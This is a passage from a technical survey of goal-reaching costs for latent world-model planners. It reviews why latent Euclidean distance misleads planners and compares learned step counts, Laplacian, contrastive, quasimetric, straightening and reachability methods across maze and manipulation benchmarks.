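Most latent planners rely on the assumption that a smaller distance to the goal's latent state means fewer steps to the goal. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM apply it to Euclidean distance, and V-JEPA 2-AC applies it to the sum of absolute differences. LeWorldModel's training does not enforce this assumption.

The prediction loss does not determine which goal is closer in latent space, because many different arrangements of the space predict equally well. Suppose the agent's latent state is at (0, 0), goal A is at (1, 0) and goal B is at (0, 2), so A is closer. If we multiply the first coordinate of every latent state by 10, and have the predictor divide that coordinate by 10 before each prediction and multiply it by 10 afterwards, predictions that were exact remain exact. But A is now 10 away and B is still 2 away. Sommer and Schilling prove that whenever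 a model predicts exactly and two goals lie in different directions from the current state, there are two equally exact versions of the model, one in which the first goal is closer and one in which the second is.

SIGReg, the term that prevents collapse, rules out this particular stretch because it pushes the variance in every direction toward 1. But it constrains only the overall cloud of latent states, not which situation goes where in the cloud. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the cloud is a round Gaussian. The goal is 2 units from the centre, and two states are each 1 unit from the centre, one directly toward the goal and one directly away from it, so they are 1 and 3 units from the goal. Now suppose we rotate every latent state about the centre, by half a turn for each unit of its distance from the centre. The goal makes a full turn and ends where it began, while the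 two states make half a turn and swap places, so the state that was nearer the goal is now farther away. The cloud looks the same as before, and the predictor can undo the rotation before predicting and redo it afterwards, so neither loss has to change. Training probably favours smoother arrangements, but the losses don't require them.

Euclidean distance is also limited because it is the same in both directions, while the number of steps between two states may not be. In the corridor with the key and the door, the agent picks up the key in one step and can never put it down again.

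### Latent distance in TwoRoom

Singh's reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of TwoRoom goals at an offset of 25 steps, but only 26% at an offset of 100, even with the budget raised from 50 steps to 150. Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, looked for the cause. The predictor was probably not at fault, since its predictions stayed useful for 75 steps and the planner looks only 25 steps ahead. Singh therefore encoded images of the dot at recorded positions and, for 7,140 pairs of positions, compared the distance between latent states with the straight-line distance.

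| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 | 0.67 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 | 0.18 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 | 0.12 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 | 0.12 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 | −0.03 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 | falling |
| 150–300 | 19.9 | falling |

The correlation over all pairs was 0.426, and most of it comes from short distances. Beyond about 80 units the latent distance is nearly flat, and beyond about 120 it falls slightly, so the planner can lower its cost by moving away from the goal. The failures fit this pattern. At an offset of 100, the agent reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units away, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failed episodes, it finished farther from the goal than it started.

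The latent state did contain the position. A linear probe recovered it from the same vectors with an average error of 1.7 units, explaining 99.2% of the variation in position ($R^2 = 0.992$).

You et al. trained their own copy of LeWorldModel and mapped the planning cost at every position the dot can occupy. Near the goal, the cost falls as the dot gets closer, but there are also low-cost pockets far away. In three failed episodes, the dot stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, at positions whose costs were in the lowest 3%, 5% and 30% of the map. These pockets may also explain why success fell when the simulator replaced the learned predictor. With exact predictions, the dot often stopped beside the doorway, where moving toward the goal raises the cost before lowering it. The learned predictor's errors may sometimes have hidden that rise.

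### Changing only the cost

Singh then tried two other costs with the same encoder, predictor and search. The first uses a linear probe to decode the dot's position from each latent state, and measures the distance between decoded positions. The second is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two latent states. Singh trained it on pairs of frames from the same recorded episode, with no information about positions. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 episodes.

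| Cost | Offset 25 | Offset 100 | Offset 100, original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 94 | 26 | 14 |
| Distance between decoded positions | 92 | 88 | 70 |
| Learned step count | 98 | 98 | 34 |

The learned step count tracks straight-line distance less closely than decoded positions do, with a correlation of 0.819 compared with 0.990. Planning with it works better because the dot cannot always travel in a straight line. The network learns from recorded episodes in which the dot can only change rooms through the door, so frames on opposite sides of the wall tend to be many steps apart. Singh matched pairs of positions by straight-line distance and compared pairs in one room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall. For positions 60 to 80 units apart, the network's average estimate was 45.0 steps within a room and 56.4 steps across the wall. Over all the matched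 distances, its estimates were 24% higher across the wall than within a room, while squared latent distance was 4% lower. The distance between decoded positions does not increase when the wall is in the way, but planning with it still worked fairly well, probably because a 25-step plan is often long enough to include the detour through the door.

Singh's conclusion that planning no longer depends on the horizon is a little too strong. With the learned cost, the agent typically reached goals at an offset of 100 in 24 to 49 steps, so these goals were usually much closer than 100 steps. Singh explains why in the earlier reproduction. A goal 100 frames ahead has to come from an episode that ran to the time limit, and the recorded agent reached its target in only 91 of those 6,056 episodes. The goal image therefore usually shows wherever the agent had wandered when time ran out.

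On the weights that Maes and colleagues released, the ranking of the two repairs reverses. Decoded positions raised success from 14% to 70%, but the learned step count reached only 34%. Singh had trained the step-count network on encoded images, but planning applies it to predicted latent states. The released model predicts less accurately than Singh's own, and the network's error was 74% larger on its predictions than on encoded images, compared with 3% for Singh's model. Adding predicted states to the training pairs cut the gap to 11%, but success was still only 34% after this change. A linear probe is more reliable on unfamiliar inputs than a neural network. Learned costs can also fail to help on other models. Sommer and Schilling's value function raised CEM's success on goals 100 steps away from 13% to 73% with LeWorldModel, but with PLDM success went from 52% to 49%.

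The single-author study covers one very simple environment, with one training seed per model. Its attempt to generalise across four trained models is the weakest part. Long-horizon success followed the quality of the latent distance, falling from 80% for the model with the best-ordered distances to 14% for the one with the worst. But several training settings differed between the good and bad models, so the cause is unclear. The paper also says that success was inversely related to prediction accuracy, but its own results don't support this, because the most accurate model had the third-highest success rate of the four, not the lowest.

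The main finding has held up in larger tests. You et al. used four tasks, 300 test problems per offset and three training seeds, and also tested the released weights. They replaced the squared distance with the length of the shortest path to the goal through neighbouring recorded latent states. At the longest offsets, success rose from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom, from 81% to 100% on Reacher, from 35% to 51% on Cube and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. The flattening also occurs in other models. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) plotted latent distance against physical distance for LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and SD-JEPA, and all three curves levelled off. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* encoded images of a ball at every legal position in two tasks. The latent cost was often informative near the goal, but farther away it could favour a similar-looking position on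 the wrong side of a wall.

### Encoded is not the same as usable

How can a vector contain the dot's position almost perfectly and yet give a distance that ignores it? Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, answered this by splitting the distance into two parts. A linear probe for position reads a small set of directions in latent space. If $P$ projects onto those directions and $\delta$ is the difference between the predicted state and the goal, then

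$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert P\delta \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)\delta \rVert^2$$

The first term, which holds the position, made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. When the planner minimised the whole distance, it solved 1.7% of a set of distant TwoRoom problems. Minimising the first term alone raised this to 90.8%, while minimising the second term alone left it at 1.7%. The probe succeeds because it can ignore the directions that don't matter, while Euclidean distance weights all 192 directions equally.

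Li and colleagues also scored one fixed set of candidate plans in different ways and compared each ranking with the true remaining path length. The rank correlation was 0.018 for latent distance, which is practically no relationship, and 0.860 for decoded position. This explains why a bigger search helps so little. Even 1,000 samples per round over 20 rounds solved only 2.5% of the problems, because the search got better at finding plans that scored well on latent distance but were actually poor. A high probe score therefore shows that the latent state contains the information, but not that a planner can use it through a particular cost function.

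Li and colleagues' learned step count, a cost function of the same kind as Singh's, raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% on their main TwoRoom test, averaged over three LeWorldModel seeds. The training pairs have to cover long gaps. Training only on frames up to 50 steps apart gave 35.0% success, compared with 97.5% for gaps as long as a whole episode. With the step counts shuffled, success was zero.

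Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, attribute part of the problem to SIGReg. It requires a variance of 1 in all 192 directions, even when fewer are enough to describe the scene, so the encoder fills the rest with variation that carries no useful signal. To find the useful directions, they fit a linear map from each latent state to the next, ignoring the actions. In their model, a direction that the map multiplies by $\lambda$ at each step has noise of variance $1 - \lambda^2$, which is 0.02 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 0.91 for $\lambda = 0.3$. They then measure the distance to the goal only along the most predictable directions.

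With plans twice the usual length, this raised success on TwoRoom from 60.0% to 96.7%. Success also rose in two PointMaze mazes, by 55 percentage points in the smaller one and 15 in the larger, so the gain is not limited to one layout. But success improved little or not at all on Push-T, Reacher and Cube. There was also no improvement for a TwoRoom model that avoided collapse with a stop-gradient instead of SIGReg, as expected if the method relies on the Gaussian structure.

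The spare directions in TwoRoom may not hold noise. The image depends only on the dot's position, so all 192 numbers must be functions of two coordinates. To give every direction its share of variance, the encoder has to bend a two-dimensional sheet of positions through the 192-dimensional space. You et al. describe the latent states this way. Methods that use only each state's nearest neighbours can unfold the sheet into a recognisable map of the two rooms, while methods that preserve straight-line distances fold the rooms onto each other. A bent sheet would also explain why latent distance falls at long range, since the part of the sheet that holds distant positions can curve back toward the goal.

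### Why the distance levels off

The flattening has a simple statistical explanation, which Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, set out. Let $X_k$ be a latent state and $Y_k$ the latent state $k$ model steps later in the same episode, where one model step is five environment steps. The average squared distance between them is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_k - Y_k \rVert^2 = B(k) - 2q(k)$$

Here $B(k)$ is the squared distance between the two average states plus the total variance of each, and $q(k)$ is the covariance between the earlier and later states, summed over components. $q(k)$ measures how much one state still helps predict the other.

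If SIGReg gives every component a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, $B$ is 192 + 192 = 384 for any gap, so the distance depends on time only through $q$. States one step apart are very similar, so $q$ is large and the distance is small. As the gap grows, the states become unrelated, $q$ approaches 0 and the squared distance approaches 384. The distance therefore approaches 19.6, close to the value of about 20 at which the distances in Singh's table level off.

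Suppose $q$ starts at 192 and loses a tenth of its value with each model step. Going from one step away from the goal to two adds about 35 to the squared distance, but going from 20 to 21 adds less than 5. A planner far from the goal has to detect that small change among all the other differences between latent states.

Yu and Ye measured both terms on 50 recorded runs in each of two environments, AntMaze and FourRoom, a four-room maze with distractors. $B$ hardly varied, and the changes in $q$ shrank as the gap grew. They also compared pairs of states five environment steps apart on the way to the same goal. For states 90 to 110 steps from the goal, with Euclidean distance as the cost, the nearer state had the lower cost in 53.4% of pairs on AntMaze and 50.3% on FourRoom, compared with 50% for guessing.

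### Learning only the order

Time-to-Goal keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor frozen and trains a small network $f$, with 1.6% as many parameters as the world model, to rearrange the latent states. The new distance is

$$d(z_a, z_b) = \alpha\, \lVert f(z_a) - f(z_b) \rVert$$

with a learned scale $\alpha$. Each training example consists of three states from one recorded episode: an anchor $z_t$, a near state $k$ steps later and a far state another $\Delta$ steps after that. The loss is

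$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big)$$

where the margin $m$ is 1. If the near state is at distance 5 and the far state at 5.4, the penalty is 0.6. If the far state is at 7, there is no penalty. Unlike the step-count networks, this one never has to predict a number of steps, only which of two states comes later.

At 90 to 110 steps from the goal, the new distance ordered only 67.7% of the AntMaze pairs and 61.5% of the FourRoom pairs correctly, but its effect on planning was large. The table gives success rates in percent on 50 problems per task, averaged over three seeds.

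| Cost | AntMaze | Cube | FourRoom | Push-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 18.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 32.7 |
| Time-to-Goal, end of the plan only | 58.7 | 63.3 | 78.7 | 51.3 | 63.0 |
| Time-to-Goal, every predicted state | 48.3 | 4.0 | 81.3 | 42.0 | 43.9 |

The second row gives results for scoring the last two predicted states, or only the last one on Cube. Its average is slightly above the 61.7% that the best version of H-JEPA, a planner that works at several time scales, reaches. The Cube gain does not come from the cost alone, because Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon from four model steps to two. Without Cube, the average still rises from 32.9% to 62.9%.

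### Grasping a cube

Cube is the hard case for this kind of cost. Scoring every predicted state instead of only the last one cut success from 63.3% to 4.0%, well below what plain latent distance achieved. Each test problem is a 20-step stretch centred on a grasp. Yu and Ye suggest that the preparatory states, as the gripper approaches and closes on the cube, still have large distances to the goal. A planner that scores each of these states will prefer actions that lower the cost early over actions that complete the grasp.

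Scoring every state in a plan would do no harm if the distance were the true number of remaining steps. No plan can lower that number by more than one per step, and the shortest plan lowers it by one at every step, so the shortest plan would also have the lowest total. The drop to 4.0% therefore suggests that the learned distance misorders some states that a plan must pass through. Ordering frames by time within recorded episodes is apparently enough to judge a plan's final state, but not every state before it.

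Better costs also leave much of the manipulation problem unsolved. With the shortest-chain cost of You et al., success at an offset of 100 was 100% on Reacher without the exact simulator, but only 74% on Cube and 36% on Push-T even with it. They suspect that contact is the cause. An image of a gripper holding a cube is almost identical to one of a gripper a few millimetres away, but only the first gripper can lift the cube. If the encoder gives both situations nearly the same latent state, a new cost may not be able to separate them, and the encoder itself may have to learn how many steps apart they are.

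## Representations trained to reflect how many steps apart states are

Recorded episodes show how many steps passed between any two of their states, so an encoder can learn from them which states are close in time. Methods differ in how they define closeness. Methods based on random walks estimate how long an agent moving at random would take to get from one state to another, while contrastive methods estimate how often one state follows another in the recordings. Quasimetric methods try to estimate the fewest steps needed to get from one state to another. Temporal straightening only discourages bends in an episode's path through latent space, without estimating step counts.

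### Random walks and the graph Laplacian

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, describes a state by where the agent tends to go from it. Under a policy $\pi$, the entry for states $s$ and $s'$ is the discounted number of future visits to $s'$:

$$M(s,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s' \mid s_0 = s)$$

Two positions on either side of a wall may look alike in an image, but their representations differ greatly if the agent rarely gets from one to the other.

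The graph Laplacian describes the same structure. Each state is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if the agent can step from one to the other. The Laplacian is a matrix with each node's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of nodes joined by an edge. Each of its eigenvectors $e_i$ assigns one number to every state, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is small if those numbers change little along edges. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore vary only over long distances, for example from one room to the next. If every node has the same number of edges, the successor representation of a random walk has the same eigenvectors, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, its eigenvalue for each non-constant eigenvector becomes proportional to $1/\lambda_i$.

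These weights also give the commute time, the average number of steps that a random walk takes to get from $u$ to $v$ and back:

$$c(u,v) = \mathrm{vol}(G) \sum_{i} \frac{\big(e_i(u) - e_i(v)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The sum covers the non-zero eigenvalues, and $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is twice the number of edges. If an encoder outputs $e_i(s)/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ for each $i$, the squared distance between two latent states is proportional to their commute time, so a planner can keep minimizing squared latent distance.

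In one example graph, two rooms have five nodes each, every node has an edge to every other node in its room, and one edge connects the rooms. The graph has 21 edges, so $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is 42. If every edge is a 1-ohm resistor, the commute time between two nodes is $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ times the resistance between them. Within a room, the resistance is 0.4 ohms, so the commute time is 16.8 steps. Between nodes in different rooms that are not ends of the connecting edge, the resistance is 0.4 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.8 ohms, so the commute time is 75.6 steps. The shortest round trips take 2 steps in the first case and 6 in the second.

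The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of this graph is about 0.3. Its eigenvector has the value 0.33 at the ordinary nodes of one room and −0.33 at those of the other. This coordinate accounts for 62.7 of the 75.6 steps between rooms, and for none of the 16.8 steps between two ordinary nodes of the same room. An encoder that keeps only a few coordinates would therefore lose local detail before it lost the difference between rooms. LeWorldModel's distances have the opposite weakness, since they are informative for nearby states but level off for distant ones.

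### ALPS

ALPS (Shehmar et al., ICML 2026) trains a network to approximate these eigenvectors, because the computation needed to find them exactly grows with the cube of the number of states. The training loss penalises differences between the latent values of states that occur close together in a recording, and a constraint keeps the coordinates from duplicating one another. ALPS then groups the recorded states into clusters, finds the shortest route over the clusters, and uses CEM to steer toward the centre of the next cluster on the route. An imitation policy trained on the recorded actions proposes CEM's initial action sequences.

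The closest earlier method to ALPS is PcLast, which also clusters its latent states but learns them with a contrastive loss so that distances reflect random-walk reachability. Shehmar and colleagues compared the two on three small mazes, without ALPS's imitation policy. With no clusters, so CEM relied entirely on the latent distance, PcLast solved 51%, 30% and 35% of the problems, while ALPS solved 94%, 92% and 91%. With 16 clusters, PcLast solved 57–62% and ALPS 94–97%. The recordings came from an agent that moved at random, which suits a distance based on random walks.

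On OGBench, the baselines learn a policy without planning. The table gives success rates in percent for four methods. Contrastive RL and QRL use the contrastive and quasimetric distances described below, respectively, and HIQL learns a value function and a policy that picks subgoals. "Long" recordings cross the maze, while "short" ones each cover only a small part of it, so the agent has to combine several recordings.

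| Task and recordings | Contrastive RL | QRL | HIQL | ALPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, large, long | 83 | 75 | 91 | 93 |
| AntMaze, large, short | 11 | 18 | 67 | 95 |
| AntMaze, giant, long | 16 | 14 | 65 | 69 |
| AntMaze, giant, short | 0 | 0 | 2 | 92 |
| PointMaze, giant, long | 27 | 68 | 46 | 67 |
| PointMaze, giant, short | 0 | 50 | 0 | 98 |
| PointMaze with teleporters, long | 24 | 4 | 18 | 40 |
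| Two cubes | 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

In these tests the agent received positions and joint readings. When it received images instead, ALPS still solved 55% of the giant AntMaze problems from short recordings, and no other method solved any.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the distance itself. In the large PointMaze with long recordings, CEM using only the Laplacian distance reached 19% of goals, but 100% once it could follow a route over the clusters. On AntMaze, CEM without the imitation policy failed on the long recordings even with a route. The imitation policy following the route without CEM reached 90% in the large maze, close to the full method's 93%. So in large mazes, the Laplacian's main contribution is dividing the maze into sensible regions.

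ALPS failed on OGBench's teleporters and on Cube with two cubes. The teleporters send the agent to a random exit, possibly in a region it can never leave. The training objective treats every transition as reversible, so teleporter entrances and exits end up close together in latent space. When the goal is near an exit, the agent heads for a teleporter despite the risk of getting stuck. On Cube, ALPS solved 68% of the problems with one cube, matching the best competitor, but 2% with two, compared with 40% for a standard value-learning method. Shehmar and colleagues explain that the Laplacian describes all objects jointly, so two identical movements of one cube are far apart in latent space if the other cube is in a different place.

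### Pulling together states that share a future

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to distinguish pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. In the temporal version, a state and a later state from the same episode form a positive pair, and later states from other pairs in the batch serve as negatives. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, maximise the following for each state $x_i$ and its later state $x_i^+$, together with a matching term that swaps their roles:

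$$\log \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 \lVert A\psi(x_i) - \psi(x_i^+)\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{j \ne i} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 \lVert A\psi(x_i) - \psi(x_j^+)\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the encoder and $A$ is a learned matrix that turns a state's vector into a prediction of a later state's vector. Because $A$ multiplies only the earlier state's vector, the distance from $x$ to $y$ can differ from the distance from $y$ to $x$.

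If training works perfectly, the exponential in the numerator is proportional to the probability that one state follows the other, divided by how common the later state is in the data. If this ratio is 100 times as large for state B as for state C, then the squared distance from the current state to B is smaller than the squared distance to C by $2\ln 100$, or about 9.2.

Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that the latent states follow a Gaussian distribution. They prove that the states between a start and a goal are then Gaussian too, and that their mean has a closed form. In the simplest case, where $A$ is the identity and regularisation is weak, the mean waypoints are evenly spaced along the straight line between the start and goal vectors, so a planner can find them without searching.

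They tested this in a two-dimensional maze with a simple controller that heads straight for its target. On its own, the controller reached nearby goals but only 18% of the most distant ones, compared with 84% when it followed the interpolated waypoints. Interpolating between latent states from VIP, a method that learns temporal distances, did not help, so learning temporal distances is not enough to make straight lines useful. For door opening and hammering with a robot hand, where observations have 39 and 46 dimensions, they measured only how close the waypoints came to the recorded ones and did not try to control the hand. Strong regularisation makes the method useless, because every waypoint shrinks toward the origin whatever the start and goal are.

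The waypoints reflect how the recorded agent travelled, so they can be indirect if the agent wandered. To address this, *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) alternates between collecting new data with its own planner and retraining, so the distances gradually come to reflect the planner's behaviour. It also derives a rule for how many waypoints each problem needs, whereas *Inference via Interpolation* leaves that choice to the user.

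### Distances that depend on direction

A quasimetric is a distance that may differ by direction, like the number of steps in the corridor where the agent can never put the key down again. It satisfies $d(x,x) = 0$ and the triangle inequality $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, but not necessarily $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$. Sommer and Schilling prove that the minimum number of steps between states is always a quasimetric, and that no symmetric distance can match it if any trip takes more steps one way than the other.

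Suppose the earlier floor plan, with two rooms of 10 by 10 cells and a door in the bottom row, also has a door in the top row that lets the agent pass only from left to right. L and R are the top cells next to the dividing wall in the left and right rooms. Going from L to R takes 2 steps, but going from R to L takes 20, because the agent has to go down, through the bottom door and up again.

Suppose a planner wants to get from R to L and uses the symmetric distance that best fits both directions, which is the average of their step counts. At R, the way to L takes 20 steps and the way back takes 2, so the average is 11. One cell further down, the counts are 19 and 3, and the average is still 11, as it is for every cell down to the bottom row. The planner's objective is therefore constant along the stretch where the agent most needs guidance.

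Two numbers per state are enough to represent the distances between L and R correctly. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) defines a simple quasimetric. In one special case, it is the largest amount by which any component of the first vector exceeds the same component of the second. If L is (2, 0) and R is (0, 20), the distance is 2 from L to R and 20 from R to L. The full version averages this maximum with the mean excess over all components. *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) proposes a more elaborate formula, IQE, that can approximate any quasimetric and adds no trainable parameters to the encoder.

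Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, prove that, apart from the sign, the optimal value functions for reaching goals are exactly the quasimetrics. The values of a policy that is not optimal generally are not. Their method, QRL, solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \;\text{ for every recorded step } s \to s'$$

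Maximising the distance between two states is like pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. By the triangle inequality, each recorded route sets an upper limit on the distance, and the maximisation raises the distance to the lowest of these limits. If the distance were symmetric, the 2 steps from L to R would also limit the distance from R to L to 2, and the planner would keep trying to go back through the one-way door.

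QRL's guarantee requires deterministic transitions and enough data to cover the states and goals. Wang, Torralba and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and gravity makes the distance between two states depend heavily on the direction of travel. They divided positions and speeds into 160 × 160 bins, which let them compute the true distances, and trained on data from a random policy. QRL was the only method that recovered the true distances accurately. Training a symmetric distance with the same objective failed, and contrastive RL inaccurately estimated the random policy's own values.

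The OGBench results are much less favourable. QRL matched ALPS on the giant PointMaze with long recordings but solved only 14% of giant AntMaze problems and almost no Cube problems. In AntMaze with images, it never solved more than 6%. The theory applies to the best possible quasimetric, not the one a network finds, and doesn't cover how to turn a good distance into good joint movements.

QRL's objective probably explains its 4% in the PointMaze with teleporters. If a single recorded trip through a teleporter ended near the goal, the objective limits the distance for that step to 1, however unlikely the outcome was. Steccanella and colleagues define their minimum action distance in the same way, as the fewest steps with any chance of reaching the target. They consider this an advantage because the distance stays the same when probabilities change, but a planner that uses it rates every gamble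 as highly as its luckiest outcome. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) instead samples several possible outcomes for each plan and averages a learned quasimetric over them.

*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) identifies a different problem in methods that require the distance to grow at the same rate in every direction. This requirement is correct only for agents that can move equally fast in all directions, and most robots cannot. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) applies directed distances to the latent planners described in earlier sections. It learns a directed cost from recorded episodes alone while training the world model, then uses that cost to rank imagined rollouts.

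### Straightening the path through latent space

Euclidean distance would count steps correctly if every episode followed a straight line through latent space at constant speed. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, presented at ICML, train the encoder toward this. Let $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$ be the change in the latent state over one step. They add a curvature loss to the latent prediction loss:

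$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\, \lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The loss is 0 if two consecutive changes point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Slight bends can add up over many steps. If each of 25 equal steps turns 14.4 degrees in the same direction, the path ends where it started, although the loss per step is only about 0.03.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues also analyse how straightening helps a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent. They assume linear latent dynamics, $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$, and call the model $\varepsilon$-straight if $A$ differs from the identity by at most $\varepsilon$. The planning cost then forms a bowl over the space of action sequences. Its condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature, leaving out directions in which the cost is completely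 flat. For a plan of $K$ steps and $\varepsilon < 1$, they prove

$$\kappa \le \kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

where $\kappa(B)$ measures how unevenly different actions move the latent state. If the action matrix $B$ is perfectly conditioned, so that $\kappa(B) = 1$, and $K = 25$, the bound is about 15,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 2.6 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. On the worst problem that the bound allows, gradient descent with the best fixed step size would need about 17,000 updates to cut its error tenfold in the first case, and three in the second. The experiments used $K = 5$, because one model step covered five environment steps, and for $K = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound is only 5. Poor conditioning of this kind is therefore more of a danger for longer plans than the ones they mostly tested.

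They planned by gradient descent toward goals that the recorded agent had reached within 25 environment steps. The table gives success rates in percent, first for executing the whole plan without new observations (open loop) and then for replanning after every model step. UMaze and Medium are PointMaze layouts.

| Latent state | Wall | UMaze | Medium | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, frozen DINOv2 features | 53 / 77 | 35 / 81 | 41 / 77 | 56 / 66 |
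| Trained projection of those features | 80 / 91 | 44 / 81 | 72 / 97 | 70 / 79 |
| The same, with the curvature loss | 91 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 83 / 99 | 77 / 85 |

Wang, Bounou and colleagues summarise the gains as 20 to 60 percentage points with open-loop planning and 20 to 30 with replanning. Part of this gain comes from simply training the projection. The curvature loss added 50 points open loop on UMaze and 7 to 11 in the other environments. The researchers attribute some of the remaining gain to the prediction loss, which straightens the latent paths even without the curvature loss because straight paths are easier to predict.

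With goals 50 steps away, the best straightened model with replanning reached a 99% success rate in the Medium maze, compared with 65% for DINO-WM. On Push-T, the best result was 36%, compared with 27% for DINO-WM. The tests left out Wall and UMaze because a goal 50 recorded steps away could be very close by the shortest route. In the mazes, distance maps of the straightened space closely matched the true shortest-path distances, although the recorded agents were far from efficient. The cost is still symmetric, so the paper recommends quasimetrics for environments with irreversible steps.

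Models with straighter latent paths do not always plan better. Liu and colleagues measured straightness on Cube as the average cosine between consecutive latent changes. LeWorldModel had the straightest paths, at 0.69, and solved 74% of the problems. Their inverse-dynamics model scored 0.62 and solved 85%, and adding measured physical states lowered the score to 0.55 and raised success to 87%. The number of directions that accounted for 95% of the movement along a trajectory was 17 for LeWorldModel, 30 for the inverse-dynamics model and 33 for the one with physical states. If all movement happened along one line, consecutive changes could only point the same way or directly backwards, so a path with a few reversals would still have a high average cosine. LeWorldModel's paths on Cube resemble this pattern, with long straight stretches and several near-reversals.

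This comparison involves one task and three models that differ in more than straightness. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026) added the curvature loss to LeWorldModel itself. Success with CEM rose from 63% to 73% on Cube and from 77% to 97% on TwoRoom, but fell by about two points on Push-T and Reacher. Straightening can evidently help a given model, but comparing straightness is a poor way to choose between models.

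Fu and Ning's own loss allows the path to bend when the agent turns. It asks the angle between two latent changes to match the angle between the actions that caused them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CGS}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{t \ne s} \big[\cos(v_t, v_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\big]^2$$

If the dot moves down and then right, the curvature loss pushes toward straightening the corner, while this loss pushes toward keeping the right angle. With CEM, this loss gave success rates of 77% on Cube, 95% on TwoRoom and 92% on Push-T, where plain LeWorldModel had 89%. On Reacher, it gave 81%, compared with 83% for the plain model, probably because the same joint command moves the arm's tip in different directions depending on the arm's pose. A network given only the action could not predict the tip's movement at all, but one also given the pose explained 98% of the variation.

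### Supervising reachability and physical distance

Planning usually requires knowing whether the goal can be reached in the steps that remain, which is less information than an exact distance. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (May 2026) introduced RC-aux, which trains a small network to estimate the probability that the agent can get from one latent state to another within $h$ steps. If two states are 8 steps apart in a recording, the correct output is yes for $h = 10$ and no for $h = 5$. The network's loss also trains the encoder. RC-aux also replaces LeWorldModel's one-step prediction loss with a multi-step one.

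Success on Wall was 84%, compared with 53% for LeWorldModel given the same amount of extra training. Success rose from 89% to 98% on TwoRoom and by three to four percentage points on Reacher and Cube, but did not improve on Push-T. On Wall, with the planner unchanged, success was 70% with multi-step prediction alone, 60% with the reachability loss alone, and 75% with both. Using the reachability estimate in the planning cost raised it to 84%. When the same model learned to predict the number of steps instead, success on Wall was 64%, lower than with multi-step prediction alone. Exact step counts from recordings may therefore be a worse training signal than yes-or-no answers about reachability.

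*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng et al., 2026) introduces SCALE, which uses measured physical states instead of time. Its loss falls as the squared latent distance between two frames becomes more correlated with the squared distance between their true positions and angles. Without this loss, LeWorldModel's rank correlation between the two distances was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. SCALE improved LeWorldModel's average success on all five tasks, by between 2.5 points on PointMaze and 10.2 on TwoRoom. In a control experiment, training the encoder to make the physical state easy to decode improved planning less consistently. SCALE needs the simulator's measurements during training, and its target is physical distance rather than number of steps, so two positions on opposite sides of a wall are treated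 as close even if it takes many steps to get from one to the other.

### Recorded steps and shortest steps

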